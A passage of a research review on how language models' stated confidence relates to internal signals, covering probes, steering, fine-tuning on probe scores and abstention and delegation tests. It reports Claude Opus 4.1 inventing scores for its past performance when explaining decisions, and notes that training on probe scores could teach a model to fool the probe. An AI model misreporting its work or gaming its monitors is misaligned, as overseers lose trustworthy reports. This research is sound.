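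In other cases the information seems to be missing from the hidden states too. Xi and colleagues gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When it chose the same wrong answer in all four, its stated confidence stayed high and the probe's score still averaged 0.67. Better reporting can't reveal an error if the hidden states contain no sign of it, or at least none that a linear probe can read.

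Here too, the probe had the benefit of training on graded answers. To see how much this training alone helps, Xi and colleagues trained a similar regression on visible features: the length of the reasoning, the number of hesitations, the token probabilities and the stated confidence itself. On the three unfamiliar sets, this regression averaged an AUROC of 0.697 for Qwen, slightly below the 0.715 of the stated confidence alone, so the probe's advantage depends on the hidden states.

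Much of the probe's advantage over stated confidence comes from separating questions the model usually answers correctly from those it usually gets wrong, a difference the model's stated confidence fails to reflect. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was only 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral.

Stated confidence departs from the internal signal partly because, as described earlier, models give nearly every answer the same few high numbers. It also changes in response to text unrelated to the answer. Zhang and colleagues put criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the question, and each raised the stated confidence and weakened its correlation with output probability. Asking the model to base its number on its final-layer probabilities made no significant difference.

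### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that a model's stated confidence departs from its internal signal because the network represents accuracy and stated confidence separately. They tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using one prompt that asked only for a solution, one that asked only how confident the model was that it could solve the problem, and one that asked for both.

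For Qwen2.5-7B, a regression on hidden states from the solution-only prompt predicted how often the model would get a question right over 50 attempts, with an $R^2$ of 0.55 on new questions. A second regression on hidden states from the confidence-only prompt predicted the model's stated confidence with an $R^2$ of 0.85. The cosine between the two regressions' weight vectors stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so the vectors were nearly perpendicular.

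Perpendicular weights don't make two signals unrelated. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, the covariance of two probes' readings is

$$\mathrm{cov}(\mathbf{w}_1^{\top}\mathbf{h},\ \mathbf{w}_2^{\top}\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{w}_1^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_2$$

Two probes can have perpendicular weights and still give perfectly correlated readings. This happens if each probe reads a different number in the hidden state and the two numbers always rise and fall together. Miao and Ungar checked for overlap in more dimensions by finding ten directions for each property. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, about the same as for random sets. But these are also angles between weights, so they don't rule out correlated readings either.

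Miao and Ungar got a different result when they computed each direction as a difference between averages (high confidence minus low, and high accuracy minus low). With the confidence-only prompt, the cosine between the two directions rose to 0.26 at layer 21, so they partly agreed. With the prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine was negative in every layer and reached −0.63.

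Miao and Ungar call this reversal the reasoning contamination effect and conclude that solving a problem interferes with rating one's confidence in it. Their design doesn't quite test that, because the combined prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The reversal therefore shows what happens when a model is asked to do both tasks, but it is little evidence about ratings given after written reasoning. They did find a practical drawback to combining the tasks, which is that steering stated confidence during a combined run also made the model solve fewer problems.

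### Steering each answer to the probe's estimate

To build a steering vector, Miao and Ungar used the confidence-only prompt with added notes telling the model to express various levels of confidence. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state when the model stated confidence below 25% from the average when it stated confidence above 75%, then averaged the differences over questions. Steering Llama-3.1-8B with this vector moved its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45.3% down to 18.2% or up to 85.8%, depending on the sign. A vector built from mathematics problems also worked on trivia, and vectors from base models worked on their instruction-tuned versions.

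Comparing hidden states within the same question keeps the question's difficulty out of the vector. It also keeps out most of what the model knows about the question, because the prompts being compared differ mainly in how confident they tell the model to sound. The vector controls the confidence number the model writes, but it may not be part of how the model normally produces that number.

The correction uses this control in two stages:

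1. A probe reads the hidden state at the end of the question and estimates the model's chance of getting it right. That estimate becomes the target.
2. The researchers look up the steering strength that produced the target number, on average, in earlier tests on other questions. They apply that strength while the model states its confidence in a separate run.

For example, if a push of strength −0.3 had produced an average rating of 40, the model gets that push when the probe estimates 40%. On mathematics problems, this cut the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

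Miao and Ungar take these results as evidence that poor calibration is a failure to read out knowledge the model already has. The probe's success supports the claim that the model has this knowledge. The steering adds little evidence, since the same procedure could make the model state any number the researchers chose. It takes the probe's estimate from the hidden states, passes it through the researchers' lookup table, and feeds the result back into the model. Printing the probe's estimate would presumably work as well, but their comparison doesn't include that option.

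### The components that inflate the number

Zhao and colleagues also measured how much individual components contribute to inflated confidence ratings. Every layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. In Qwen2.5-3B, nearly all the most influential components were MLPs in the last third of its 36 layers. When the researchers removed components one at a time, the MLP in layer 30 had the largest effect. In Llama-3.2-3B, an attention head in layer 14 had the largest effect, followed by a late MLP and a head in layer 13. Removing any one of several early Llama MLPs changed nothing, although they had also looked important.

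Zhao and colleagues used the same method to find the components that favour the model's factual answer. In Qwen, only about three of the top ten were also among the top ten for stated confidence. This small overlap fits Miao and Ungar's view that the network produces the answer and the rating largely separately.

They then altered the ten most important confidence components at the last token of the prompt in two ways. In mean ablation, they replaced each component's output with its average from runs in which the right answer had replaced the model's wrong one. In steering, they subtracted from each component's output part of the average difference between the original and corrected runs. The table shows the ECE on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. The last column uses the steering strength that worked best on those same questions, so it somewhat overstates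 how well steering works.

| Model and questions | Unaltered | Mean ablation | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 |

The components clearly affect how high the ratings are. It is less clear whether altering them makes the ratings more informative, because each intervention makes the same change on every question. A badly overconfident model becomes better calibrated if all its ratings fall. After ablation, Llama's Brier score on PopQA was 0.161, almost the same as the 0.16 that a model would get if it were right 20% of the time and always stated 20%. Llama's ratings may therefore have become nearly constant. Zhao and colleagues report no AUROC, which would show how well the ratings still separate right answers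 from wrong ones.

Ordinary rescaling did at least as well in that case. Fitting a two-parameter curve to Llama's stated confidence on half the graded answers brought the ECE on the other half to 0.008. Zhao and colleagues say they weren't trying to beat such methods, and they treat their improvement as further evidence that the components cause the inflation. It is weaker evidence that removing the inflation reveals an accurate signal underneath.

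### Detecting a disturbance is not predicting a failure

A near-perfect probe may still be useless for confidence if it detects the wrong thing. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave five models arithmetic problems with two to four steps, with earlier answers already filled in. In the corrupted versions, they had replaced one of those answers with a wrong one, for instance by adding two numbers that should have been multiplied. They then scored the same probe in two ways:

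$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{detect}} = \Pr\left[g(\text{corrupted}) > g(\text{clean})\right]$$

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{fail}} = \Pr\left[g(\text{corrupted, failed}) > g(\text{corrupted, did not fail})\right]$$

The probe detected corrupted problems with an AUROC of 0.985 to 0.997. Its AUROC was also above 0.91 for every kind of error absent from its training data, so it hadn't just learned what particular kinds of error look like. But its AUROC for failure, where the model solves the clean version of a problem and gets the corrupted version wrong, was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is chance.

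The two results are compatible. A probe that scored every corrupted problem 0.99 and every clean one 0.01 would detect corruption perfectly, but it couldn't predict which corrupted problems the model would get wrong, because they would all have the same score. Whether the model gets a corrupted problem wrong depends on what it does next, such as whether it uses the wrong value or works the step out again.

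An AUROC near 0.5 for predicting failure doesn't establish that the hidden states contain no information about whether the final answer is wrong. The probe was trained on corruption labels, so a probe trained on failures might detect information that this one missed. Failures were also scarce, because the models without extended reasoning solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems and corruption lowered their accuracy by a few points. And the group that "did not fail" includes problems the model gets wrong in both the clean and corrupted versions.

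The models' stated confidence did not help identify wrong answers either. Goel and colleagues report that the ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale and that answers rated lowest were wrong about as often as those rated highest, but they give no figures for this.

They also tried using the probe to trigger corrections while the model worked. On 65 corrupted problems with Qwen2.5-3B, telling the model to recheck its work changed no outcomes. Having it regenerate the previous step corrected 21 wrong answers but made 16 right ones wrong. Sampling several continuations and keeping the one with the least error-like hidden state corrected four answers and made one wrong. On Llama-3.1-8B, this last method corrected four and made none wrong.

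Regenerating the previous step removed much of the disturbance, reducing the share of corrupted problems on which the probe fired from 96–100% to 32–39%. Accuracy barely improved, so the state that the probe detects probably isn't the immediate cause of most wrong answers. Regeneration helped most when the unit was wrong and did harm when the percentage was wrong, but with 9 to 16 problems of each type, those differences could easily be noise.

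### When "internal" means output probability

Many comparisons of stated and internal confidence don't use hidden states. Zhang and colleagues, who compare 30 models, measure internal confidence as the probability of the chosen option or, for open-ended questions, as how much the meaning of sampled answers varies. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also compares the uncertainty a model expresses with this variation in meaning, and finds only a moderate correlation. It reports that a single direction in the hidden states governs the expressed uncertainty. A weak correlation with either measure doesn't show how well a model's stated confidence matches what a probe could find in its hidden states.

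Output probability isn't one fixed quantity either, because the probability of an answer depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested how much this matters with five models and four sets of questions, or 20 combinations. They kept the answer, its grade and the stated confidence fixed, and changed only the prompt under which they measured the answer's probability. To avoid penalising long answers, they used the geometric mean over the answer's $n$ tokens:

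$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t\right)^{1/n}$$

After the bare question, the average score was 0.149. After the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability, it was 0.732. The ranking of answers changed as well:

| Measure | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 |
| Output probability after the bare question | 0.568 |
| Output probability after the original prompt | 0.757 |

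A researcher who used the bare question would therefore conclude that a model's stated confidence is a better measure of its confidence than its probabilities are, while one who used the original prompt would conclude the opposite. The better measure changed with the prompt in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only cases where the difference between the measures was statistically clear under both prompts.

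Most of the change came from the instruction. When Kim and Kang asked only for a short guess, with no mention of confidence, output probability already performed as well as stated confidence. The instruction probably helps because a chat model would normally answer a bare question in a sentence, so without it a one-word answer gets a low probability whether or not it is right. Multiple-choice questions largely avoid this problem. When the models had to reply with a letter, the prompt had little effect on AUROC and never changed which measure did better. Zhang and colleagues' main comparison also uses fixed options, so it is less exposed to the problem than studies of free-form answers.

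Stated confidence can depend more on how an answer is written than on whether it is right. Kim and Kang had models rate supplied answers and found that a right answer got only 0.056 more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer. Writing the same right answer in its standard form instead of an accepted alternative raised confidence by 0.114, about twice as much.

### Training the report to match a probe

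Steering requires access to the network on every run. Xi and colleagues instead used the probe to create training data, so that the trained model states better confidence numbers by itself. They sampled 20 responses to each trivia question, scored each one with the probe, and replaced the confidence the model wrote with the probe's score. In one response, Qwen wrongly named York as the first British European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The probe's score was 0.665, so they changed the 85 to 66 and left the answer unchanged. Another language model removed responses whose wording no longer matched the number. They then fine-tuned a new model on 10,000 of the edited responses.

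| Qwen3-14B | ECE, trivia | ECE, other sets | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.825 | 0.715 |
| Trained on each response's probe score | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.928 | 0.783 |
| Trained on the question's average probe score | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.930 | 0.785 |

The new numbers were essential, since the same training with the original numbers left an ECE of 0.522 on the other sets. *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (Cacioli, 2026) tries a similar approach on models whose stated confidence averages about 95% to 99%. Probes on most of these models reach an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88. Such training doesn't always work. The pre-registered test in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) used agreement among sampled answers as the target and gave a negative result.

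Xi and colleagues' trained model states its chances of being right more accurately, possibly because it learned to draw on the signal that the probe detected. In that case, the number it states would depend on the internal state that makes the answer right or wrong. Alternatively, the model may have learned a new mapping from the question to a number, for instance by topic, so that the number depends only on the kind of question. Both explanations involve hidden states, as everything in the network does, so showing that the number depends on hidden states would not distinguish them.

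Several details fit the second explanation. The question's average score was at least as good a training target as the individual response's score, so the model didn't have to learn anything specific to a response. Even the individual scores correlated at 0.987 with the question's average. Xi and colleagues also fine-tuned the base version of Qwen, whereas the probe had read the hidden states of the reasoning version. Any signal the fine-tuned model draws on must therefore either be shared by the two versions or have developed during fine-tuning.

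Xi and colleagues offer evidence for the first explanation. They also trained a model on the share of sampled answers that were right, which estimates the model's accuracy on a question more closely than the probe does. Its ECE on the other sets was 0.227, twice that of the model trained on the probe's scores. They argue that the probe's score depends only on what the hidden states contain, so a model trained on it can reproduce it on new questions, while the rest of the variation in accuracy has to be memorised. This is plausible, but a pattern based on topic and fame would also be in the hidden states and easy to learn.

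### An intervention that would separate the two

A decisive test has to change whether the model can answer a question without changing the question itself. One way is to disrupt recall by blocking the flow of information from a person's name at the layers where the model retrieves facts, as Cheang and colleagues did for another purpose, and to check that accuracy falls. Stated confidence should then fall too if it draws on the internal signal, but stay about the same if it comes from the type of question. The block must leave the topic and how well known the name is readable in later hidden states. Otherwise, stated confidence could fall even if it comes from the type of question, because the model would have lost the information that confidence is based on.

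Researchers could also teach the trained model new facts, such as the birthplaces of 500 obscure politicians, using text that never mentions confidence. If the model's stated confidence depends on the internal signal, it should then rise for questions about those birthplaces. Questions about the same politicians' occupations serve as a control, because the names have become just as familiar but the model still can't answer.

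Patching is a more direct test, but its results are harder to interpret here. A hidden state from a different question carries over that question's topic as well as its signal, so the stated number would probably change under either explanation. Using two responses to the same question, with the same answer but different probe scores, avoids this problem, but the scores differ so little that there may be hardly any effect to measure. Steering along the probe's direction would give a larger change, but the researchers would need to fit a new probe to the trained model and compare the result with equally large pushes in other directions. Running the same test before the confidence training would also help, because an effect that appears only afterwards suggests that training created the connection between the signal and the stated number.

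### Why the probe stops being an independent check

Before this training, if the model states 95% and the probe reads 0.4, the disagreement gives a developer a reason to check the response. Training removes the disagreement whether or not the probe is right, so agreement afterward mostly shows that the training worked. On the quarter of responses where Qwen had originally been most overconfident relative to the probe, the trained model's stated confidence was within 0.16 of the probe on average.

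A model trained on a probe's scores also learns the probe's mistakes. When Qwen gave the same wrong answer in every option order, neither the probe nor the trained model's stated confidence indicated the error. Lu found that several probes track the model's own verdict more closely than the truth. Training on such a probe's scores teaches the model to state that verdict more consistently.

Xi and colleagues scored all the responses before training and never trained the model directly to get particular probe scores. Doing so could teach the model to produce hidden states that give the desired score without improving its underlying estimate. Even with fixed scores, fine-tuning changes the hidden states, so the original probe may no longer measure what it did before. Checking the trained model requires graded answers that were not used to fit the probe or choose the training data. These should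 include many cases where the original probe was confidently wrong.

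## Whether confidence guides what the model does

An animal or a language model can reveal uncertainty without describing it, for example by declining a question it would probably get wrong. Tests of declining, delegating and wagering therefore avoid the main weakness of stated confidence. These tests are still limited, because a system can decline hard questions without separately estimating how likely it is to be right.

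### Animals that decline, wait and wager

Psychologists developed these tests for animals, which can't rate their confidence in words. Hampton (2001) showed rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, tested whether they could pick it out from a set. On some trials they could decline the test before seeing the set and get a less preferred food instead. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* reports that longer delays made the monkeys less accurate and more likely to decline. But when they could decline, their accuracy on the tests they took stayed high even after long delays.

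A monkey could learn to decline the test after every long delay, much as a probe can learn that a topic is hard. That rule wouldn't make it more accurate on the long-delay tests it chose to take than on those it had to take. The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose, which suggests that their choices depended on whether they remembered the particular picture.

In a wagering test by Kornell, Son and Terrace, monkeys picked out a picture they had seen before and then touched one of two icons. One icon gave a large reward if the monkey had been right and nothing if it had been wrong, while the other always gave a small reward. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after right answers than after errors.

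How long a rat waits for a reward can reflect its confidence in its choice. In *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence* (Kepecs et al., 2008), rats judged which of two odours dominated a mixture and then waited for a delayed reward. They waited longer when they were more likely to have chosen correctly. Before the rats learned the outcome, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, fired at rates that matched a mathematical model of confidence. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* also found that rats' waiting time reflected their confidence much better than reaction time did.

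*Metacognition in human decision-making* describes an experiment in which Kiani and colleagues had monkeys judge the direction of moving dots. On some trials, the monkeys could instead take a smaller but certain reward. The researchers recorded from neurons whose firing rates build up with the evidence for one direction, so the signal that might lead a monkey to take the safe reward was closely tied to the signal that drove its judgement.

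### Whether declining requires a judgement about oneself

The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Meta-cognition in animals: A skeptical look* (2008), argued that ordinary beliefs and desires of varying strength could produce such behaviour. Suppose a right answer earns a reward worth $R$, a wrong one earns nothing, and declining earns a smaller reward $r$. If $p$ is the strength of the animal's belief that the left-hand picture is the right one, choosing it has an expected value of $pR$. The animal should decline when

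$$pR < r, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p < \frac{r}{R}$$

If declining is worth 60% of the full reward, the animal declines whenever $p$, the strength of its belief about a picture, is below 0.6. To do this, it doesn't need a second belief about how reliable the first one is.

In the same article, Carruthers proposed a gatekeeper mechanism. When two competing plans are nearly equal in strength, it stops the animal from acting on the slightly stronger one and prompts it to gather information. Critics reply that such a mechanism evaluates the outputs of other mental processes and controls what happens next, which is what many psychologists mean by metacognition. So part of the dispute is whether metacognition requires only monitoring and control, or also requires the animal to represent its own state as a mental state.

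Hampton's design weakens one version of the objection, because his monkeys chose whether to take the test before the test pictures appeared. They couldn't have declined because two visible options seemed equally good. A weak memory might still have made them more likely to decline without any judgement about the memory. Hampton (2019) holds that monkeys are sometimes metacognitive and that some of this metacognition appears to rely on introspection of private mental states.

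The same objection applies to language models. If a model has to reply with a number from 1 to 4 to choose an answer, or 5 to abstain, it gives each of the five tokens a score. It may abstain simply because the token "5" gets the highest score.

### Free abstention by four models

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton adapted the animal tests for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, all now older models. In the first of four phases, the models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers rescaled the probability of the chosen option to bring it closer to the models' actual accuracy, using a temperature fitted on other questions, and called the result calibrated confidence. The models couldn't abstain in this phase, so this measure can't include a decision to abstain.

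The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option. GPT-4o was told that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did, and that it should choose 5 if it didn't see a clearly correct one. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Even though it abstained on more than half the questions, its accuracy on those it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Compared with the first phase, it gave 229 fewer wrong answers but also 337 fewer right ones.

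To find out what predicted abstention, the researchers fitted a logistic regression:

$$\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D)$$

$C$ is the calibrated confidence from the first phase. $D$ measures how easy the question is by the share of 20 GPT-4o runs, with shuffled options, that got it right. Without the $D$ term, the model is equally likely to answer or abstain when $C = -\beta_0/\beta_C$. The paper calls this point the implicit threshold and puts it at about 77% for GPT-4o. However, the coefficients it lists for a regression on confidence alone, 2.746 and −4.871, give a threshold of 56%, so the figure depends heavily on what else the regression includes. The change from abstaining to answering is gradual. Near the threshold, raising confidence by 0.1 makes abstention about 12 percentage points less likely.

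The researchers compared confidence with three rival predictors. They measured fit by pseudo-$R^2$, which is zero when a regression does no better than predicting the overall abstention rate for every question.

| Predictor of GPT-4o's abstention | Pseudo-$R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | 0.106 |
| Question difficulty | 0.019 |
| Topic and wording, summarised by a small text encoder | 0.017 |
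| How well Wikipedia articles found by a search match the question | 0.005 |

Confidence is clearly the best predictor of abstention, including when all four predictors are in the regression. But the full regression reaches only 0.139, so it leaves much of the abstention unexplained. The control for topic and wording is also fairly weak, because it keeps only 23% of the variation in the encoder's output. Difficulty mattered more for Gemma, where it still predicted abstention after the researchers accounted for confidence.

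Stated confidence also predicted abstention. In a separate run, the researchers asked each model to rate its confidence in the answer it had given in the first phase. Adding this rating to a regression that already included calibrated confidence and the other predictors improved the prediction in all four models. Since the rating was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, its link to abstention fits Kumaran's view that stated confidence partly reflects how ready a model is to stand behind an answer.

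### Steering Gemma towards answering or abstaining

A correlation can't show that confidence causes abstention, so the third phase intervened on Gemma's hidden states. The researchers worked at the last token of the prompt, just before Gemma chose one of the five options. For each question they computed a margin, the calibrated probability of the best answer minus that of abstaining:

$$m = \max_{i \in \{1,\dots,4\}} C_i - C_5$$

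For the steering vector, they subtracted the average hidden state on 25 low-margin questions from the average on 25 high-margin ones.

On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest steering towards low confidence raised this rate to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The effect peaked at layer 31, halfway through the network.

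The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how steering produced these changes. This method divides the total effect of an intervention into parts that pass through measured intermediate variables, called mediators. The first mediator was the change in the margin:

$$M_1 = m_{\text{steered}} - m_{\text{unsteered}}$$

The second was a change in policy, meaning how likely Gemma was to abstain at a given probability of its best answer. In the regressions, one unit of steering raised $M_1$ by 0.11, and each unit of $M_1$ lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. Multiplying the unrounded coefficients gives an effect of −0.55, or 67.1% of the total effect of −0.82. The policy change accounted for another 26.2%. The researchers conclude that steering works mainly by shifting confidence from abstention to the real answers.

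### When the mediator contains the outcome

The 67.1% figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the margin includes the probability of abstaining. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the margin fell below zero. The unsteered margin and $M_1$ therefore determine whether Gemma abstained. Almost any intervention that changes abstention must change $M_1$, whether or not it affects confidence in the answers.

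Suppose that Gemma's best answer has a probability of 0.37, abstaining has 0.25, and the other three answers share the remaining 0.38. These are close to its real averages without steering. Now suppose an intervention doubles the weight of option 5 and does nothing else. The weights add up to 1.25 instead of 1, so the new probabilities are

$$C_{\text{best}} = \frac{0.37}{1.25} \approx 0.30, \qquad C_5 = \frac{0.50}{1.25} = 0.40$$

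Gemma now abstains. The best answer still has 49% of the probability shared by the four answers, so Gemma's evaluation of them hasn't changed. But the margin has fallen from 0.12 to −0.10, and the researchers would count this as a shift in confidence. The strong negative correlation they found between changes in the two probabilities (−0.89) is unsurprising, since all five probabilities must add up to 1.

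The steering vector has the same problem. Selecting high-margin questions partly selects questions on which Gemma was unlikely to abstain, so the vector may directly push Gemma towards or away from option 5.

Several controls rule out simpler explanations. The researchers built the vector only from questions Gemma had answered correctly, so it isn't a contrast between right and wrong answers or between answering and abstaining. They also balanced the chosen option numbers, so the vector is unlikely to be biased towards one digit from 1 to 4. Adding question difficulty to the mediation analysis left the share that passed through the margin at about 71%. None of these controls separates the vector or the mediator from the probability of abstaining.

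The two groups used to compute the vector differed in confidence about the answers themselves. The best answer had an average probability of 0.64 in the high group and 0.29 in the low group, while abstaining had 0.12 and 0.27. Excluding the abstain option, the best answer had about 73% of the remaining probability in the high group and 40% in the low group. The vector therefore probably reflects a real difference in confidence, but the experiment can't show how much of the steering effect comes from that difference.

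Steering changed how often Gemma abstained far more than it improved the choice of questions to answer. If steering lowered Gemma's confidence while preserving the ranking of its answers, Gemma should have kept the answers it was surest of and become more accurate. With the strongest low-confidence steering, it answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. Without steering, on the full set of 1,000 questions, it answered 72.8% and got about 57% of those right.

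A cleaner test would build the vector from the first phase, when there was no abstain option, and measure confidence as the best answer's share among the four answers. The researchers built it from the second phase because steering vectors usually work best in the setting they come from. They did compute shares among the four answers for a different analysis, which compared the first two phases without steering. Those shares changed more between phases on questions the models later declined than on questions they answered. So abstaining without steering probably involves some re-evaluation of the answers, not just extra weight on option 5.

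### Telling the model how sure it has to be

In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. This tests whether models can apply different rules to the same confidence. Confidence again came from the first phase, so the overlap that affects the steering analysis doesn't arise. With the instructed threshold $T$ and confidence $C$ both in percent, the regression is

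$$\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_T T + \beta_C C + \beta_D D)$$

For GPT-4o, adding confidence to a regression on the threshold alone raised pseudo-$R^2$ from 0.105 to 0.241. Difficulty added almost nothing after that. Ignoring its small contribution, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when

$$T \approx -97.6 + 1.80\,C$$

A model that followed the instruction perfectly would switch from answering to abstaining at $T = C$. At a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o switched at a threshold of about 46%, so it often abstained when the instruction called for an answer. The multiplier of 1.80 means each extra point of confidence raised the switching threshold by 1.80 points.

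| Model | Abstained freely (second phase) | Threshold points offset by one point of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 1.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 1.05 |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 1.49 |

The rates of free abstention show how much a model's general caution can vary. The researchers left a 70-billion-parameter Llama out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. Gemma barely responded to the original threshold instruction, so they tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's result therefore shows that it can follow such a rule but doesn't establish that it does so reliably.

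The fourth phase gives strong evidence that the instructions change behaviour, because the researchers set the threshold themselves. They didn't set the model's confidence, so the evidence for its role in this phase is correlational. The causal evidence about confidence comes from the steering experiment, which has the overlap described above.

### Why the position before the answer matters here

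Steering just before the answer changed whether Gemma abstained, but Kumaran and colleagues found that it doesn't change stated confidence. Timing partly explains the difference. In the abstention test, the hidden state at the last prompt token directly produces the choice between the answers and option 5, so any information that determines the choice must reach that position. The model rates its confidence later, when it can draw on hidden states that have processed the answer.

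Despite the null result for stated confidence, the earlier position can still contain information about it. Probes on Gemma's hidden states just before it answered the multiple-choice questions explained 39% of the variance in its later ratings and 58% in calibrated confidence. At the last token of the question, before the options appeared, they explained none. Multiple-choice prompts include the candidate answers, so the network can begin to evaluate them before choosing one, whereas in the trivia questions that Kumaran and colleagues used, it had no answer to evaluate yet.

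These results suggest at least two signals, one that affects whether the model commits to an answer and another that affects how it rates the answer afterwards. The weak correlation between calibrated and stated confidence also suggests this, as does the fact that each improves the prediction of abstention. The researchers say the results are consistent with second-order confidence but don't establish it. However, the two steering experiments used different questions, vectors and outcomes, and the network might make the same kind of evaluation twice, once from the options and again from the finished answer.

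Neither calibrated nor stated confidence captures everything that leads to abstention. After the researchers accounted for both, a probe on the hidden states before the answer still predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.77, which fell only to 0.75 when they also accounted for difficulty, topic and the full spread of probabilities over the four answers. They don't know what this extra information is, but it isn't hidden knowledge of the right answer in a form their correctness probe could detect, because that probe's scores didn't help predict abstention.

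### Delegating to a teammate

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, also borrowed from animal research, but let models delegate questions to a teammate. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how the teammate did on 50 earlier questions. It then answers or delegates each new question, trying to get as many right as possible for the team. A model that uses its own confidence should keep the questions it finds easy and delegate the ones it finds hard.

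Ackerman tested models released from early 2024 to August 2025 on science and factual questions, in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. The main measure was the partial correlation between a model's decision to answer a question and whether it had got that question right in an earlier test. This is the correlation that remains after a regression removes the influence of other variables, here the question's topic, type and length and, for science questions, a human rating of difficulty. For models that provided token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

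Many models showed a positive correlation, but the highest was only 0.3. Correctness is an imperfect stand-in for confidence, because a model can be confident and wrong. When Ackerman used the entropy of the model's earlier answer probabilities instead, the best model reached nearly 0.5. More recent models generally did better.

Surface cues often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own uncertainty did. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy, so the models were delegating questions they tended to get right. Several models delegated more when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions.

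The game still compared well with asking for a confidence rating. In most cases, the models' decisions in the game were more closely related to answer entropy, and less closely related to surface cues, than their ratings were. The models' explanations for their decisions were less trustworthy. Claude Opus 4.1 was never told how many of the earlier questions it had got right, but it sometimes invented a score. It claimed 11 out of 50 when it delegated one question and 32 out of 50 when it kept another.

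A model can have a useful confidence signal and still make poor decisions about when to delegate. OpenAI's models tended to answer too many questions themselves, and some models were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above that of its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

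Carruthers's objection applies to the standard game because "delegate" competes directly with the possible answers. Ackerman therefore tested a version, close to Hampton's design, in which the model first decides whether to answer and sees the question again only if it chooses to answer. The relationship between delegation and uncertainty was weaker but generally remained, so direct competition between tokens can't account for all of it. The network might still produce a weak candidate answer and delegate because it is weak, without representing that weakness as a fact about itself.

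### Changing an answer the model can't see

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from an earlier test, learns that its previous answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one. The prompt doesn't show the previous answer, so the model has to work out what it would have said. In a neutral version, the prompt says that the response was lost in transmission and asks the model to choose again. The score is the increase in changed answers as a share of the largest possible increase:

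$$\text{lift} = \frac{\text{change rate in game} - \text{change rate in neutral version}}{1 - \text{change rate in neutral version}}$$

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game, the lift is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. Many models had a positive lift, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

Picking at random, choosing an implausible option or adding noise to the decision could also produce a positive lift. Ackerman tested for each by checking whether accuracy stayed above chance on questions the model first got wrong, whether the model switched to its original second choice, and whether its probabilities became more spread out. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini showed, on both multiple-choice sets, a lift that none of these strategies could explain.

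All the models were more likely to change answers they had been unsure of. This is sensible when a model doesn't know which answer it gave, but it isn't what the game requires. A model that can reproduce its earlier answer should be able to avoid it most reliably when it was sure of it. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) has since extended the behavioural approach to tasks that require models to act on what they and others know.

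### Responding to risk and choosing how hard to think

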